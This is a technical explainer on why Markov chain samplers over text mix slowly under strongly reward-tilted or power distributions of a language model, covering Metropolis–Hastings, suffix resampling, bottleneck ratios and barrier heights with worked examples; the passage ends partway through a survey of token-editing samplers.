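# Why Markov chains over text get trapped when a language model is strongly tilted towards reward, and whether tempering and parallel chains free them

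## What is a reward-tilted text distribution, and how does a Markov chain sample from it?

A language model is a computer program that gives every possible text a probability. Reward tilting changes those probabilities without changing the program. A separate function gives each text a score, called its reward, and texts with high rewards become more probable while the rest become less probable. Sampling from the tilted probabilities is much harder than sampling from the model itself. Researchers often use a Markov chain, a random process that revises a text repeatedly, with each revision depending only on the current version. When reward counts heavily, the samples can be misleading because the chain may stay among close variants of one answer for its whole run, even though quite different answers also have high probability after tilting.

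### The base model and the target

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole text y with n tokens is the product of these (the prompt, which stays fixed throughout, is left out of the notation):

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

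The last token is a marker that ends the text. Sampling is easy because p is a product of next-token probabilities. We draw a token, append it, compute the probabilities for the next one, and repeat until we draw the end marker. The unmodified model that supplies p is called the base model.

The reward r(y) is a number for the complete text. It may come from a neural network trained on human preferences, from a program that checks an answer, or, in machine translation, from an automatic measure of quality. The reward-tilted distribution combines the two:

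π(y) = p(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) exp(λ r(y)), summed over all texts

The reward coefficient λ sets how heavily reward counts. At λ = 0 the target is the base model. If one text scores 0.2 higher than another, the tilt multiplies the base model's odds in its favor by e (about 2.7) at λ = 5 and by about 22,000 at λ = 50. Many papers divide the reward by a temperature β instead of multiplying it by λ, in which case λ = 1/β.

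The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one, but it is a sum over too many texts for any computer to evaluate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ texts of exactly 200 tokens, and each would need its own reward. Z is also the average of exp(λ r(y)) over texts drawn from the base model, so one could instead draw a manageable number of texts and weight each by exp(λ r(y)). *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) points out that this fails if the base model seldom writes high-reward texts, because the draws then contain few or none of them.

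Rejection sampling also needs too many draws when λ is large. If the maximum reward is known, we can draw texts from the base model and keep each text y with probability exp(λ(r(y) − maximum)). The kept texts follow the target distribution exactly. But with λ = 50, a text that scores 0.5 below the maximum has only about a 1 in 72 billion chance of being kept.

Nor can one write a sample from the target token by token, as one does with the base model. Under the target, the probability of a next token v after a given prefix is proportional to

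p(v | prefix) × average of exp(λ r) over all base-model completions of the prefix followed by v

The model provides the first factor with no extra computation. The second measures how well texts that begin this way score, and computing it exactly requires going through every completion. The reward is defined on whole texts, so choosing the first token correctly depends on everything that might follow.

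### The same distribution as the optimum of training

The target also turns up in the theory of fine-tuning. Developers often train a copy of the model, call it q, to earn high reward while penalising it for drifting away from the base model. The quantity to maximise is

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q is an average over texts drawn from q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average, again under q, of log(q(y)/p(y)). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and collecting the logarithms gives

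J(q) = −β E_q[log(q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β)))] = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π)

with π the tilted distribution at λ = 1/β. The term β log Z does not depend on q, so J is largest when the remaining divergence is zero, that is, when q equals π. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an inference problem in which the base model is the prior and the exponentiated reward is the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the short proof with β written out.

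Training and sampling therefore both aim to approximate π. Training fits one set of weights for all prompts at once, which makes the approximation worse for any single prompt. A Markov chain works on one prompt, needs no access to the weights, and can in principle come as close to π as the available compute allows. Faria and Smith contrast this with best-of-n sampling, which draws n texts from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Increasing n pushes the result further towards extreme reward, including reward that an imperfect scoring function assigns by mistake, whereas running a chain for more steps with λ held fixed should only bring it closer to the same π.

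### The power distribution

One choice of reward needs no scoring function at all. Let the reward of a text be its own log-probability, r(y) = log p(y), and set λ = α − 1. Then

p(y) × exp((α − 1) log p(y)) = p(y)^α

and the target is the power distribution, proportional to p(y) to the power α. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed it as a way of getting better reasoning out of a base model without training. For α above 1 it favours texts that the model already finds likely. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, make the connection with training explicit by inserting this reward into the objective above.

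Lowering the temperature sharpens a language model's output with little extra compute, but it does not produce the power distribution. It raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains the difference in terms of normalisation, which happens at every token under low temperature but only once, over complete texts, under the power distribution.

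Karan and Du show the effect with texts of two tokens. The text ab has a weight of 0.40, ba and bb have 0.25 each, and aa has zero. (The weights add up to 0.90, but rescaling them would not change the comparisons.) With α = 2, the power distribution squares the weight of each text. Texts that begin with a then have a total weight of 0.40² = 0.16, and those that begin with b have 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so a comes first 56% of the time. Low-temperature sampling instead adds the weights for each first token and then squares the sums, which gives 0.40² for a and 0.50² for b, so a comes first only 39% of the time. It picks b more often because b has more possible continuations, even though the single most likely text starts with a.

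*PreSTO* (2026), a paper on speeding up power sampling, also traces the difficulty of writing token by token to the sum over future continuations. Estimating that sum from a few trial completions does not help much. Talwar and colleagues note that completions run to hundreds of tokens and that their log-weights differ by hundreds of units, so the single best completion determines the whole estimate.

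### Metropolis–Hastings

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm gets round Z by never computing a probability on its own, only ratios of two. It produces a sequence of complete texts. At each step it draws a candidate y′ from a proposal distribution q(y′ | y), which may be almost any rule for turning the current text y into another one. (This q has nothing to do with the trained copy above.) It then accepts the candidate with probability

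A = min{1, [π(y′) q(y | y′)] / [π(y) q(y′ | y)]}

If the chain accepts y′, then y′ becomes the current text. Otherwise the chain stays at y and records y again as a sample. Both π(y′) and π(y) are divided by the same Z, so Z cancels from their ratio, leaving p(y′) exp(λ r(y′)) divided by p(y) exp(λ r(y)), which a computer can evaluate. The two q terms correct for a proposal rule that favors moves in one direction. If the rule often turns long texts into short ones but seldom does the reverse, these terms make the chain accept the shortening moves less often.

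A distribution is stationary for a chain if one step leaves it unchanged: draw the current text from it, take a step, and the new text follows the same distribution. The acceptance rule makes π stationary. To see this, multiply the target probability of y by the chance of proposing and accepting y′ from there. The result is

min{π(y) q(y′ | y), π(y′) q(y | y′)}

and swapping y and y′ does not alter it. In equilibrium, then, as much probability flows from y to y′ as flows back, for every pair of texts, and no text gains or loses overall.

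Suppose there are only two texts, A with target probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, and the proposal always suggests the other one. From B the chain always accepts A. From A it accepts B with probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The flow from A to B is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the flow back is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Each time the chain rejects B, it records A again. Without these repeats, the record would alternate A, B, A, B, and the two texts would appear equally probable.

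A chain with stationary distribution π must also be irreducible and aperiodic for the distribution of its current text to approach π from any starting point. Irreducible means that the chain can get from any text to every other text of positive target probability in some number of steps. Aperiodic means that the numbers of steps in which it can return to a text are not all multiples of some number greater than one. Together, these properties ensure convergence if texts have a maximum length, as they always do in practice.

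### How many steps are enough

Total variation distance measures how far a chain's distribution is from its target. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. Suppose the target gives half its probability to proofs by algebra and half to proofs by geometry. If a chain starts with an algebraic proof and is still almost certain to hold one after 1,000 steps, its distribution is at a total variation distance of about 0.5 or more from the target, no matter how varied those algebraic proofs are.

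The mixing time is the number of steps the chain needs, from the worst possible starting text, to bring this distance down to a chosen level, often 1/4. Running the chain for that many steps again at least halves the bound on the distance.

Two chains can share a target and satisfy every condition for convergence, yet differ enormously in mixing time. Suppose A and B now have probability 0.5 each, and the chain switches between them with probability s at every step. Starting from A, the distance to the target after t steps is ½(1 − 2s)ᵗ. This drops below 1/4 after four steps when s = 0.1, but takes about 347,000 steps when s is one in a million. The convergence theorem applies to both chains because it guarantees only that some rate of convergence exists.

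Karan and Du warn that the number of steps their own method requires can grow exponentially if the starting text or the proposal distribution is poor, and that long token sequences aggravate the problem. Talwar and colleagues describe current samplers for the power distribution as exact in the limit of infinite compute but far from exact with a practical amount.

### Suffix resampling

We still have to choose a proposal that suits text. The one that matters most here comes from *QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a paper on machine translation. Faria and Smith also used it in QAlign, their method for steering a language model with a reward at the time of use. Each step works as follows.

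1. Pick a position i in the current text, with equal chance for each of its n positions.
2. Keep the tokens before i and delete the rest.
3. Let the base model write a new ending, which gives a text of n′ tokens.
4. Score the new text and accept or reject it.

The acceptance probability turns out to be very simple. Call the kept prefix a, the old ending b and the new ending b′. The base model gives the old text the probability p(a) p(b | a) and the new one p(a) p(b′ | a). The chance of proposing the new text from the old is (1/n) × p(b′ | a): pick position i, then write b′. The chance of the return move, with the same i, is (1/n′) × p(b | a). Put these into the Metropolis–Hastings ratio:

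[p(a) p(b′ | a) exp(λ r(new)) × (1/n′) p(b | a)] / [p(a) p(b | a) exp(λ r(old)) × (1/n) p(b′ | a)]

Every base-model probability appears once above the line and once below. They all cancel, which leaves

A = min{1, exp(λ(r(new) − r(old))) × old length / new length}

Length here includes the end marker, so position i exists in both texts. Sometimes more than one position can lead from one text to another, but the flows balance for each position and therefore in total.

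Suppose λ = 5, the current text has 200 tokens and a reward of 0.8, and the proposal has 250 tokens and a reward of 0.6. The reward factor is exp(5 × (0.6 − 0.8)) = exp(−1), about 0.37, and the length factor is 200/250 = 0.8, so the chain accepts the proposal with probability 0.37 × 0.8, about 0.29. The reverse move gives exp(1) × 1.25, about 3.4, so the chain would always accept it.

The formula contains no model probabilities, so a chain can run on a commercial model whose provider returns only text. But the endings must come from the same distribution p that appears in the target. If the proposals are sampled at a lower temperature or come from another model, the probabilities of both endings no longer cancel, and the ratio must include them.

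The base model's probabilities also remain in the acceptance ratio for the target that *QUEST* mainly uses, which is proportional to exp(λ r(y)) and doesn't include the base model. The ratio then has an extra factor, p(b | a)/p(b′ | a), which makes the chain less likely to accept endings that are probable under the base model. QAlign uses the tilted target, which *QUEST* includes as a variant. The acceptance rule for the tilted target also applies to the power distribution, with r = log p, and Karan and Du build their sampler on moves of this kind.

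As printed, the pseudocode in *QUEST* advances its counter only when it accepts a proposal, so the list of texts it returns leaves out the repeats from rejected steps. The two-text example above shows how leaving them out changes the proportions.

Each step generates half a text on average, since the position where regeneration starts is chosen uniformly at random. Faria and colleagues estimate that drawing T samples of N tokens each takes about (T + 1)N/2 generated tokens, roughly half of what independent sampling needs. But the steps must run one after another, and each requires a reward evaluation. On one graphics processor, their 128-step chains took around six hours for 2,000 source sentences and passages, while independent sampling took one hour. Mixing times should be compared with compute budgets of this size.

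In practice, people monitor the acceptance rate. Faria and Smith tuned β until their chains accepted about half of all proposals, which led them to λ = 1 with one reward model and λ = 2 with another. They take the high rate as a safeguard against getting stuck in a single mode, a group of texts that the chain rarely leaves. This inference is weak because the acceptance rate measures how often the text changes but not how much. A chain that keeps rewriting the last sentence of a proof can accept half its proposals without ever reaching a different method of proof.

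### Single-token edits

The other main kind of move replaces one token and leaves all the others as they are. In its simplest form the chain picks a position and a random token from the vocabulary. Such a proposal is symmetric, so the q terms cancel, but the base-model probabilities now stay in:

A = min{1, exp(λ(r(new) − r(old))) × p(new) / p(old)}

A more refined form, Gibbs sampling, draws the replacement from the target distribution for that position given every other token. The chain then accepts every draw, but it must score each candidate token. In the version that Faria and colleagues describe, the candidates are the k tokens that the model ranks highest at that position, and k is generally large. Replacement never changes the length of a text, so the chain also needs insertions and deletions to cover texts of all lengths.

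A single-token edit can depend on the words both before and after the position being edited, and it can fix an early mistake without discarding the text that follows. But Faria and colleagues rejected such edits for translation because a chain that moves only between neighbouring texts may get trapped and then need a very large number of steps.

In theory, suffix resampling is not confined in this way. Whenever it picks the first position, it resamples the whole text, so it can reach any text that the base model can write in one step. The chain is irreducible and aperiodic, and the tilted distribution is stationary for it at every value of λ. With a text of 200 tokens, however, it picks the first position only once in 200 steps on average, and the new text must then be accepted over one that the chain has been improving for some time. The chain may therefore be useless in practice even though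 it is correct in all these respects.

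## Why does a larger reward coefficient slow the chain down?

Suffix resampling can reach any text in one step at every value of λ, so the chain is slow because it rarely makes the moves available to it. How often it makes them depends partly on λ and partly on what the base model tends to write.

### What counts as a mode

For a Markov chain over texts, a mode is a set of texts that has substantial target probability and that the chain rarely leaves. The usual statistical definition, a point more probable than its neighbours, doesn't work here because texts have no neighbours until someone chooses a way of changing them.

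A chain that edits single tokens has to change the pronouns and verbs one at a time to turn a first-person short story into a third-person one. The half-changed versions are improbable under almost any language model and form a barrier, so for this chain the two versions lie in separate modes. If the chain also has a move that rewrites the whole story from one person to the other, it can pass between the versions in a single step, and they belong to the same mode even though the target distribution is the same.

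### The bottleneck ratio

To put a number on "rarely", let S be any set of texts and let the chain be in equilibrium, so that its current text follows the target π. The bottleneck ratio of S is the probability that the chain leaves S in the next step, given that it is in S now:

Φ(S) = Σ π(y) P(y, y′) / π(S), summed over all y in S and all y′ outside S

Here P(y, y′) is the probability that one step takes the chain from y to y′, with proposal and acceptance both included. Many papers call the same quantity conductance. Let Φ, without an argument, stand for the smallest value of Φ(S) among all sets whose target probability is at most one half. A standard theorem then gives

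mixing time to distance 1/4 ≥ 1/(4Φ)

If a chain in equilibrium starts inside S and is outside it t steps later, it must have stepped out of S at least once. At each step, the probability that the chain is in S and steps out is π(S)Φ(S), so the probability that it starts inside and ends outside is at most t π(S)Φ(S). Dividing by π(S) shows that a chain started inside S is outside it after t steps with probability at most tΦ(S). The target has at least half of its probability outside S, so while tΦ(S) is below 1/4, the total variation distance between the chain's distribution and the target is more than 1/4. This argument averages over starting texts in S, but at least one of them must be as bad a start as the average, and the mixing time is defined by the worst start.

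*Lower Bounds on Mixing*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, derives the same bound in a different way. If the chain starts from the target restricted to S, the first step moves its distribution by exactly Φ(S) in total variation, and no later step can move it by more than that.

The limit of one half on a set's target probability excludes sets that a chain should seldom leave. For example, a set with 99% of the target probability should have a small bottleneck ratio even when the chain is working well.

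The bound can only prove that a chain is slow. One set with a small ratio is enough to do this, but a large ratio for one set doesn't rule out a small ratio for another. For text, it is much easier to show that a chain is slow than to guarantee that it is fast.

### Two good families

Suppose the base model has two families of good answers to a prompt, A and B. Each family has total probability 0.001 under the base model, and every text in it has reward 1. All other texts have reward 0. To keep the arithmetic exact, let every proposal be a whole new text sampled from the base model. The chain accepts a proposal with probability min{1, exp(λ(r(new) − r(old)))}. This is the acceptance rule for suffix resampling without the length factor, which drops out because the chain does not choose a position.

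From a text in A, the chain can leave in two ways. The base model writes a text from B with probability 0.001, and the chain always accepts it because the reward is the same. Or the base model writes a text from neither family, with probability 0.998, and the chain accepts it with probability exp(−λ). The bottleneck ratio of A is therefore

Φ(A) = 0.001 + 0.998 exp(−λ)

and the target probability of A is 0.001 exp(λ) / (0.002 exp(λ) + 0.998).

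| λ | Target probability of A | Chance of leaving A per step | Average steps before leaving | Lower bound on mixing time from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 | less than 1 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.0077 | 129 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.00105 | 957 | 239 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.00100 | 1,000 | 250 |

At λ = 0 the chain draws independent texts from the base model. It leaves A almost at once, since A has only a thousandth of the target probability. At λ = 5 the chain stays in A for 129 steps on average, and 87% of its departures lead back to ordinary text. (The two families together have less than half of the target probability at this λ, so the theorem also applies to their union. The union's ratio is slightly smaller than that of A alone, which raises the bound from 32 to 37.) At λ = 10 the two families together have 98% of the target probability. The chain takes almost a thousand steps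 to leave A, and about 96% of its departures go straight to B.

Raising λ from 5 to 10 cuts the chance of leaving to less than a seventh of its previous value, but raising λ from 10 to 20 lowers that chance by only about 4%.

### Refusal and rarity

The two terms in Φ(A) explain this pattern. The term 0.998 exp(−λ) reflects how rarely the chain accepts worse text. It shrinks by a factor of e for every unit added to λ, so the delay it causes grows exponentially. The term 0.001 reflects how rarely a proposal lands in the other good family, B, and does not depend on λ. Most departures from A pass through ordinary text until λ reaches about 6.9, where the two terms are equal. At larger values, most departures are direct jumps to B, which keep the chance of leaving from falling below 0.001.

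The same split exists for any Metropolis–Hastings chain, since it can leave a set only if it proposes a text outside and then accepts it. *Spectral gaps for a Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in infinite dimensions* (2011) uses this to derive two bounds on conductance, one by considering only acceptance and the other by assuming that the chain accepts every proposal. A chain that proposes leaving a set once in 200 steps has a bottleneck ratio of at most 1/200 there, even if λ is zero. In the two-family example, the proposal bound is too loose to be useful, because 99.9% of proposals from A fall outside A. Nearly all of these are poor texts, so the chain rarely proposes a good text outside A.

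That refusal grows exponentially is not a quirk of the example. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, prove a similar result for single-token changes. A masked language model predicts a blanked-out token from the words on both sides of it. Their chain picks a position at random, blanks the token there and draws a replacement from the model's scores divided by a temperature τ, so a low τ corresponds to a large λ. They consider a set S in which every token whose replacement could take the chain out of S is the model's first choice for its position, and beats each replacement that would do so by a margin of at least Δ in score. Each such replacement then has probability at most exp(−Δ/τ). There are at most |V| of them, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, which gives

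Φ(S) ≤ |V| exp(−Δ/τ) and mixing time ≥ exp(Δ/τ) / (4|V|)

provided that S has at most half of the stationary probability. With a vocabulary of 30,000 and a margin of 20, the bound is about 4,000 steps at τ = 1 and about 2 trillion at τ = 0.5. With a margin of 10 at τ = 1 it comes to less than one step and is useless, because so many replacements are available that their small probabilities could add up.

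Sana and colleagues treat whether real models have sets with such margins as an empirical question. For BERT, a widely used masked model, they offer a different kind of evidence. They took texts of 100 tokens, exactly 90 of which were exclamation marks, and computed the expected change in the number of marks after one step. The expected change was positive in all 200 sampled texts, at both τ = 0.5 and τ = 1, so the chain tends to add exclamation marks at the boundary, where it would have to lose them to escape. They infer that the escape time grows exponentially with the length of the text. This inference rests on a sample of boundary texts, and slow escape implies slow mixing only if a good part of the stationary probability lies elsewhere, which the drift measurement does not test.

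Sana and colleagues also prove that, for texts of n tokens, the chain mixes in a number of steps proportional to n log n when the tokens influence one another weakly enough, which a high temperature ensures. They estimate that BERT needs a τ between 10 and 11, about ten times the temperatures at which it writes coherently, although in their experiments the chain already mixed fast at much lower temperatures. Unlike in reward tilting, the chain has no base probability p(y), because a masked model's token predictions are not consistent with any single distribution over texts. The theorem still holds because it uses only the scores at individual positions.

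For the power distribution, where α takes the place of λ, Talwar and colleagues observe that a chain with a large α accepts almost only proposals of higher likelihood, much like hill climbing.

A chain that is stuck because proposals from B are rare needs a different remedy from one that is stuck because it rejects them. If A and B each had base probability one in a million, the floor would also be one in a million, and at large λ the chain would stay in A for a million steps on average. Tempering, which lowers λ for a while, makes the chain more likely to accept worse text, but only a different proposal can make texts from B come up more often.

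### The exact rate for whole-text proposals

The bottleneck bound gives a minimum. For whole-text proposals the exact rate is known. Let w(y) = π(y)/p(y) be the ratio of target to base probability, and let w* be its largest value. From any text x, the chance of moving to another text y is

p(y) × min{1, w(y)/w(x)} ≥ p(y) w(y)/w* = π(y)/w*

So each step behaves, with probability 1/w*, like a fresh draw from the target. The probability that the chain has had no such draw after t steps is (1 − 1/w*)ᵗ, and its distance from the target is at most that probability. Wang (2020) proves in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* that the distance does not shrink any faster. From the text with the largest ratio, every step is either a rejection or a fresh draw from the target. According to *Convergence Rate of Multiple-try Metropolis Independent sampler* (2021),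 Jun Liu worked out the eigenvalues of such chains for a finite number of states in 1996.

In other words, the relaxation time is w*. The relaxation time is roughly the number of steps in which the slowest-fading part of the chain's error shrinks by a factor of e. In the two-family example

1/w* = 0.002 + 0.998 exp(−λ)

and the relaxation time is 1 at λ = 0, 115 at λ = 5, 489 at λ = 10 and 500 at λ = 20. If each family consists of many texts, none with a noticeable share of its own, the mixing time to distance 1/4 is about log 4 times as long, or some 680 steps at λ = 10. The bottleneck ratio of A guaranteed 239. It does better as a bound on the relaxation time, which can never be less than 1/(2Φ), or 478 steps here.

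The formula also shows how λ acts when rewards take many values. The text with the highest reward has the largest ratio, so w* = exp(λ r_max)/Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the average reward under the target. Hence

d(log w*)/dλ = r_max − average of r under π

The relaxation time never falls as λ rises, and its logarithm grows at a rate equal to the gap between the best possible reward and the average reward under the target distribution. In the example, this gap is 0.998 at λ = 0 and still 0.77 at λ = 5, but only 0.02 at λ = 10, because nearly all the target probability is then on texts with the top reward. The relaxation time levels off at one divided by the base probability of the top-scoring texts, here 1/0.002 = 500.

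On real prompts, the relaxation time may have no such low ceiling. A reward model outputs decimal scores, and the highest score may belong to a single text with a base probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. The relaxation time could then keep growing far beyond the length of any feasible run. But it is a worst-case figure, because one text with an extremely high score can determine w* even if the target gives that text a negligible share of the probability. The rest of the distribution may settle much sooner.

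A good starting text does not improve the rate. Wang shows that, in the long run, the distance from the target shrinks by the same factor per step from every start. A more lenient measure of distance does not generally help either. Total variation counts a near miss as wrong, but *Exact Convergence Analysis for Metropolis-Hastings Independence Samplers in Wasserstein Distances* (2021) establishes the same rate for many distances that make allowance for near misses. If w has no upper bound, the error can fail to shrink even geometrically, and *Poincaré inequalities for Markov chains* (2022) gives an example. When texts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so w is bounded and this cannot happen.

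Rejection sampling depends on the same ratio. It keeps a draw with probability 1/w*, so at λ = 10 it needs 489 draws per sample on average. Unlike the chain's samples, these are independent. Wang compares the two methods by the variance of an average over many proposals and finds that the chain's variance can be almost twice as large, as it is in the two-family example. After 10,000 proposals at λ = 10, an estimate of the share of A has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with rejection sampling and 16 with the chain. The chain's practical advantage is that it can be run without knowing w* or the maximum reward.

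This result also gives a weak guarantee for suffix resampling. If texts have at most L tokens, suffix resampling rewrites the whole text at least once every L steps on average. Comparing the two chains' flows between each pair of texts shows that its relaxation time is at most L × w*, or about 98,000 steps in the example with a limit of 200 tokens and λ = 10. Suffix resampling can be far quicker if good texts share beginnings, because it can then improve a text in stages. If A and B differ from the first token, it needs the same lucky proposals as before and tries for them less often.

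### A trapped chain and a concentrated target

At λ = 20, a chain in family A rejects 99.8% of proposals. If B instead had reward 0, like ordinary text, A would have 99.9998% of the target probability, and a chain in A would reject 99.9% of proposals. In both cases, the chain produces a long run of texts from A with few changes. This run represents the target accurately in the second case, because almost all of the target probability is in A. In the first case, half of it is in B, so the samples misrepresent the target until the chain has moved between the families many times.

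The error is likely in short runs. In the two-family example at λ = 20, a chain that starts in A has an 88% chance of staying there for 128 steps, the length of the translation chains in *QUEST*. If it does, the estimated share for A is 100%, but the correct figure is 50%. The usual error estimate for that share, which is based on how much the samples vary, would be zero.

The relaxation time does not distinguish the two cases either. It is 500 steps when B is good and 1,000 when B is worthless, because a chain starting from ordinary text then has half as many good texts to find. When B is worthless, though, a chain that has found A already represents the families in the right proportions. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu argue in *Reasoning with Sampling* (the *Cutting at Decision Points* paper) that any suffix-resampling sampler quickly reaches a power distribution with nearly all of its probability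 on one line of reasoning, and that the hard case is a target with comparable probability on several. Their argument assumes that the proposals produce the favoured text often enough, and in the example with one good family the wait is a thousand steps.

Increasing λ can turn the hard case into the easy one, because two families seldom have exactly the same reward. Suppose that A scores 1 and B scores 0.9. At λ = 20, the target puts 88% of its probability on A and 12% on B. At λ = 50, it puts less than 1% on B. But at either value, a chain that finds B first takes about 1,000 steps to reach a text from A.

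Zhang, Tan and Ou (2023), in *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models*, show this dependence on starting points outside text. They trained a model on 1,000 numbers, 750 near −2 and 250 near 2, and sampled from it with a chain that makes small moves. Chains started from the training data reproduced the 3:1 proportions. Chains started from random noise found both groups, but in different proportions, although the model and the moves were the same. The 3:1 result was not evidence of correct sampling either, because the trained model made the peak at −2 less probable than the one at 2. Zhang and colleagues explain that the weights of separated modes may be arbitrary when a chain mixes only within each mode.

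Starting chains from texts in different families can therefore reveal a trap. If one chain starts and stays in A while another starts and stays in B, they cannot both be sampling the families in the right proportions. But this test requires a text from B to start from, and a chain that has stayed in A for its whole run will not have produced one.

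## Can a chain cross the improbable text between two good answers?

A chain that has found one good answer may have to pass through a bad text to reach another. The chain's moves determine how bad that text must be, since a larger move may skip it altogether.

### Barrier height

Take two texts y and y′ and consider every path from one to the other in which each step is a move that the chain can make. The worst point of a path is the text on it with the lowest target probability. The best path is the one whose worst point is least bad, just as the easiest route between two valleys goes over the lowest pass. The barrier height compares that worst point with the starting text:

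H(y → y′) = min over paths of [max over texts m on the path of log(π(y) / π(m))]

If the height is zero, the chain can cross without visiting any text less probable than y. At a height of 9.2, even the best path includes a text about 10,000 times less probable than y.

When every path leads through such a text, no proposal rule can make the crossing easy. In equilibrium, a chain cannot step into a text m more often than it holds m, so for any other text y

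π(y) P(y, m) ≤ π(m), and therefore P(y, m) ≤ π(m) / π(y)

The argument uses only the fact that π is stationary. It applies equally to random edits and to edits proposed by a neural network.

### Two capitals

Suppose a chain has to get from "Paris is the capital of France" to "Rome is the capital of Italy" by changing one word at a time. Whether it changes the city or the country first, it must pass through a false sentence. Let the two true sentences have equal target probability, and let each false sentence be 10,000 times less probable than either true one. To begin with, each step edits either the city or the country, chosen at random, and the only places available are Paris, Rome, France and Italy.

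With blind proposals, the chain always proposes the other word. From a true sentence, it rejects this proposal 9,999 times in 10,000, so it takes 10,000 steps on average to reach a mixed sentence. From there it always accepts the next proposal, but half of the time this restores the original sentence, so the full crossing takes 20,002 steps on average.

If a masked language model makes the proposals and its predictions match the target exactly, the chain accepts every proposal. But with "France" in place, the model fills the first blank with "Rome" only once in 10,001 draws. The crossing still takes 20,004 steps on average, even though the acceptance rate has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 100%.

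The masked model does have an advantage with a full vocabulary. A blind proposal that picks one of the six words and one of 50,000 replacements at random suggests one of the two useful edits only once in 150,000 steps, so the crossing takes about 3 billion steps. The masked model rarely proposes nonsense and needs about 60,000 steps, but both counts still include the factor of 10,000.

Changing both words at once removes the barrier, because the chain can then move directly from one true sentence to the other. In the version with two cities and two countries, a chain that proposes one of the four combinations at random crosses in about four steps.

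With more places to choose from, the two words also have to fit each other. Suppose there are 200 equally probable pairs of capital and country. A model that fills both blanks independently produces "Rome" with "Italy" once in 40,000 draws, but one that draws the city first and then a country to match produces that pair about once in 200. *Query-Efficient Rejection Sampling for Parallel Masked Diffusion* (2026) describes this weakness in language models that start from a text of blanks and fill in several per step, without accounting for how the tokens drawn together depend on one another.

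Filling both blanks independently can be slower than editing one word at a time. With 200 capitals, a single edit can pair France with any of 199 wrong cities, or Paris with any of 199 wrong countries. Each of these edits is unlikely, but together they let a single-edit chain using the masked model leave a true sentence in about 2% of steps and reach some other true sentence after about 100 steps. The chain that fills both blanks independently takes about 200. The barrier for single edits is still 9.2, because its height depends only on the best route, not on the number of routes. Reaching Rome in particular still takes roughly 20,000 single edits.

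### Fluency barriers and reward barriers

For the reward-tilted distribution, the comparison between the starting text y and an intermediate text m splits into two parts:

log(π(y) / π(m)) = log(p(y) / p(m)) + λ(r(y) − r(m))

The first part is the fluency barrier, which comes from the base model and exists even at λ = 0. It covers any text to which the base model assigns low probability, including a grammatical but false sentence about Rome. The second part is the reward barrier, which is zero at λ = 0 and grows in proportion to λ.

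Suppose the mixed sentences are 10,000 times less probable than the true ones under the base model, and a fact-checking program gives true sentences a reward of 1 and false ones 0. Under the target, a mixed sentence is then about 1.5 million times less probable than a true one at λ = 5, and about 220 million times less probable at λ = 10. If the reward measured politeness, all four sentences would score the same and the factor would stay at 10,000 for every λ. A reward can also lower a barrier when the intermediate text scores higher than the starting text.

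Suffix resampling from the base model faces only the reward barrier. When it cuts the Paris sentence at the first word, the model may write "Rome", and "Italy" then follows naturally, so the chain changes answers without passing through the mixed sentence. The base probabilities also cancel from the acceptance rule. At λ = 0, the relaxation time is at most the maximum number of tokens in a text, however high the barriers are for single-token edits. When λ is above zero, the chain may have to pass through a text with a lower reward. It also takes longer to reach other good answers when they are rare, but this delay is not caused by a barrier.

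The cancellation also works for other text generators. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on language models that fill in blanks, draws candidates for a single token from the model's sharpened predictions. These predictions are also a factor in the paper's target, so they cancel in the acceptance ratio, leaving only a correction for the effect on the remaining blanks.

With a hard constraint, the reward barrier can be infinite. If a text must be a valid formula, changing one bracket of a matching pair makes it invalid and gives it zero probability under the target, so a chain of single-token edits cannot change the pair. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses larger moves for such targets. Its chain starts from a text that obeys a grammar, and each step picks a random prefix of the current text and builds a proposal from it.

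For the power distribution, the reward is log p, so both barriers come from log p and add up to α log(p(y)/p(m)). At α = 4, a mixed sentence that is 10⁴ times less probable under the base model becomes 10¹⁶ times less probable under the target. Suffix resampling removes one of the four factors of 10⁴. If the chain had to pass through that sentence, it would still accept it with a probability of only 10⁻¹² each time it was proposed.

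### Samplers that edit one token at a time

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers built several text samplers that work by editing tokens. Their language models are now far out of date, but the experiments show what happens when proposals change one token, several tokens or a whole sentence.

In *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks Behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) sampled from masked models, which don't directly give a probability for a whole text. They defined one by blanking out each token in turn, adding up the model's scores for the original tokens and exponentiating the sum. At each step, their chain blanked out one position, drew a replacement from the model, and accepted or rejected it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. They tested it on translation into English and on free text of 15 to 45 tokens.

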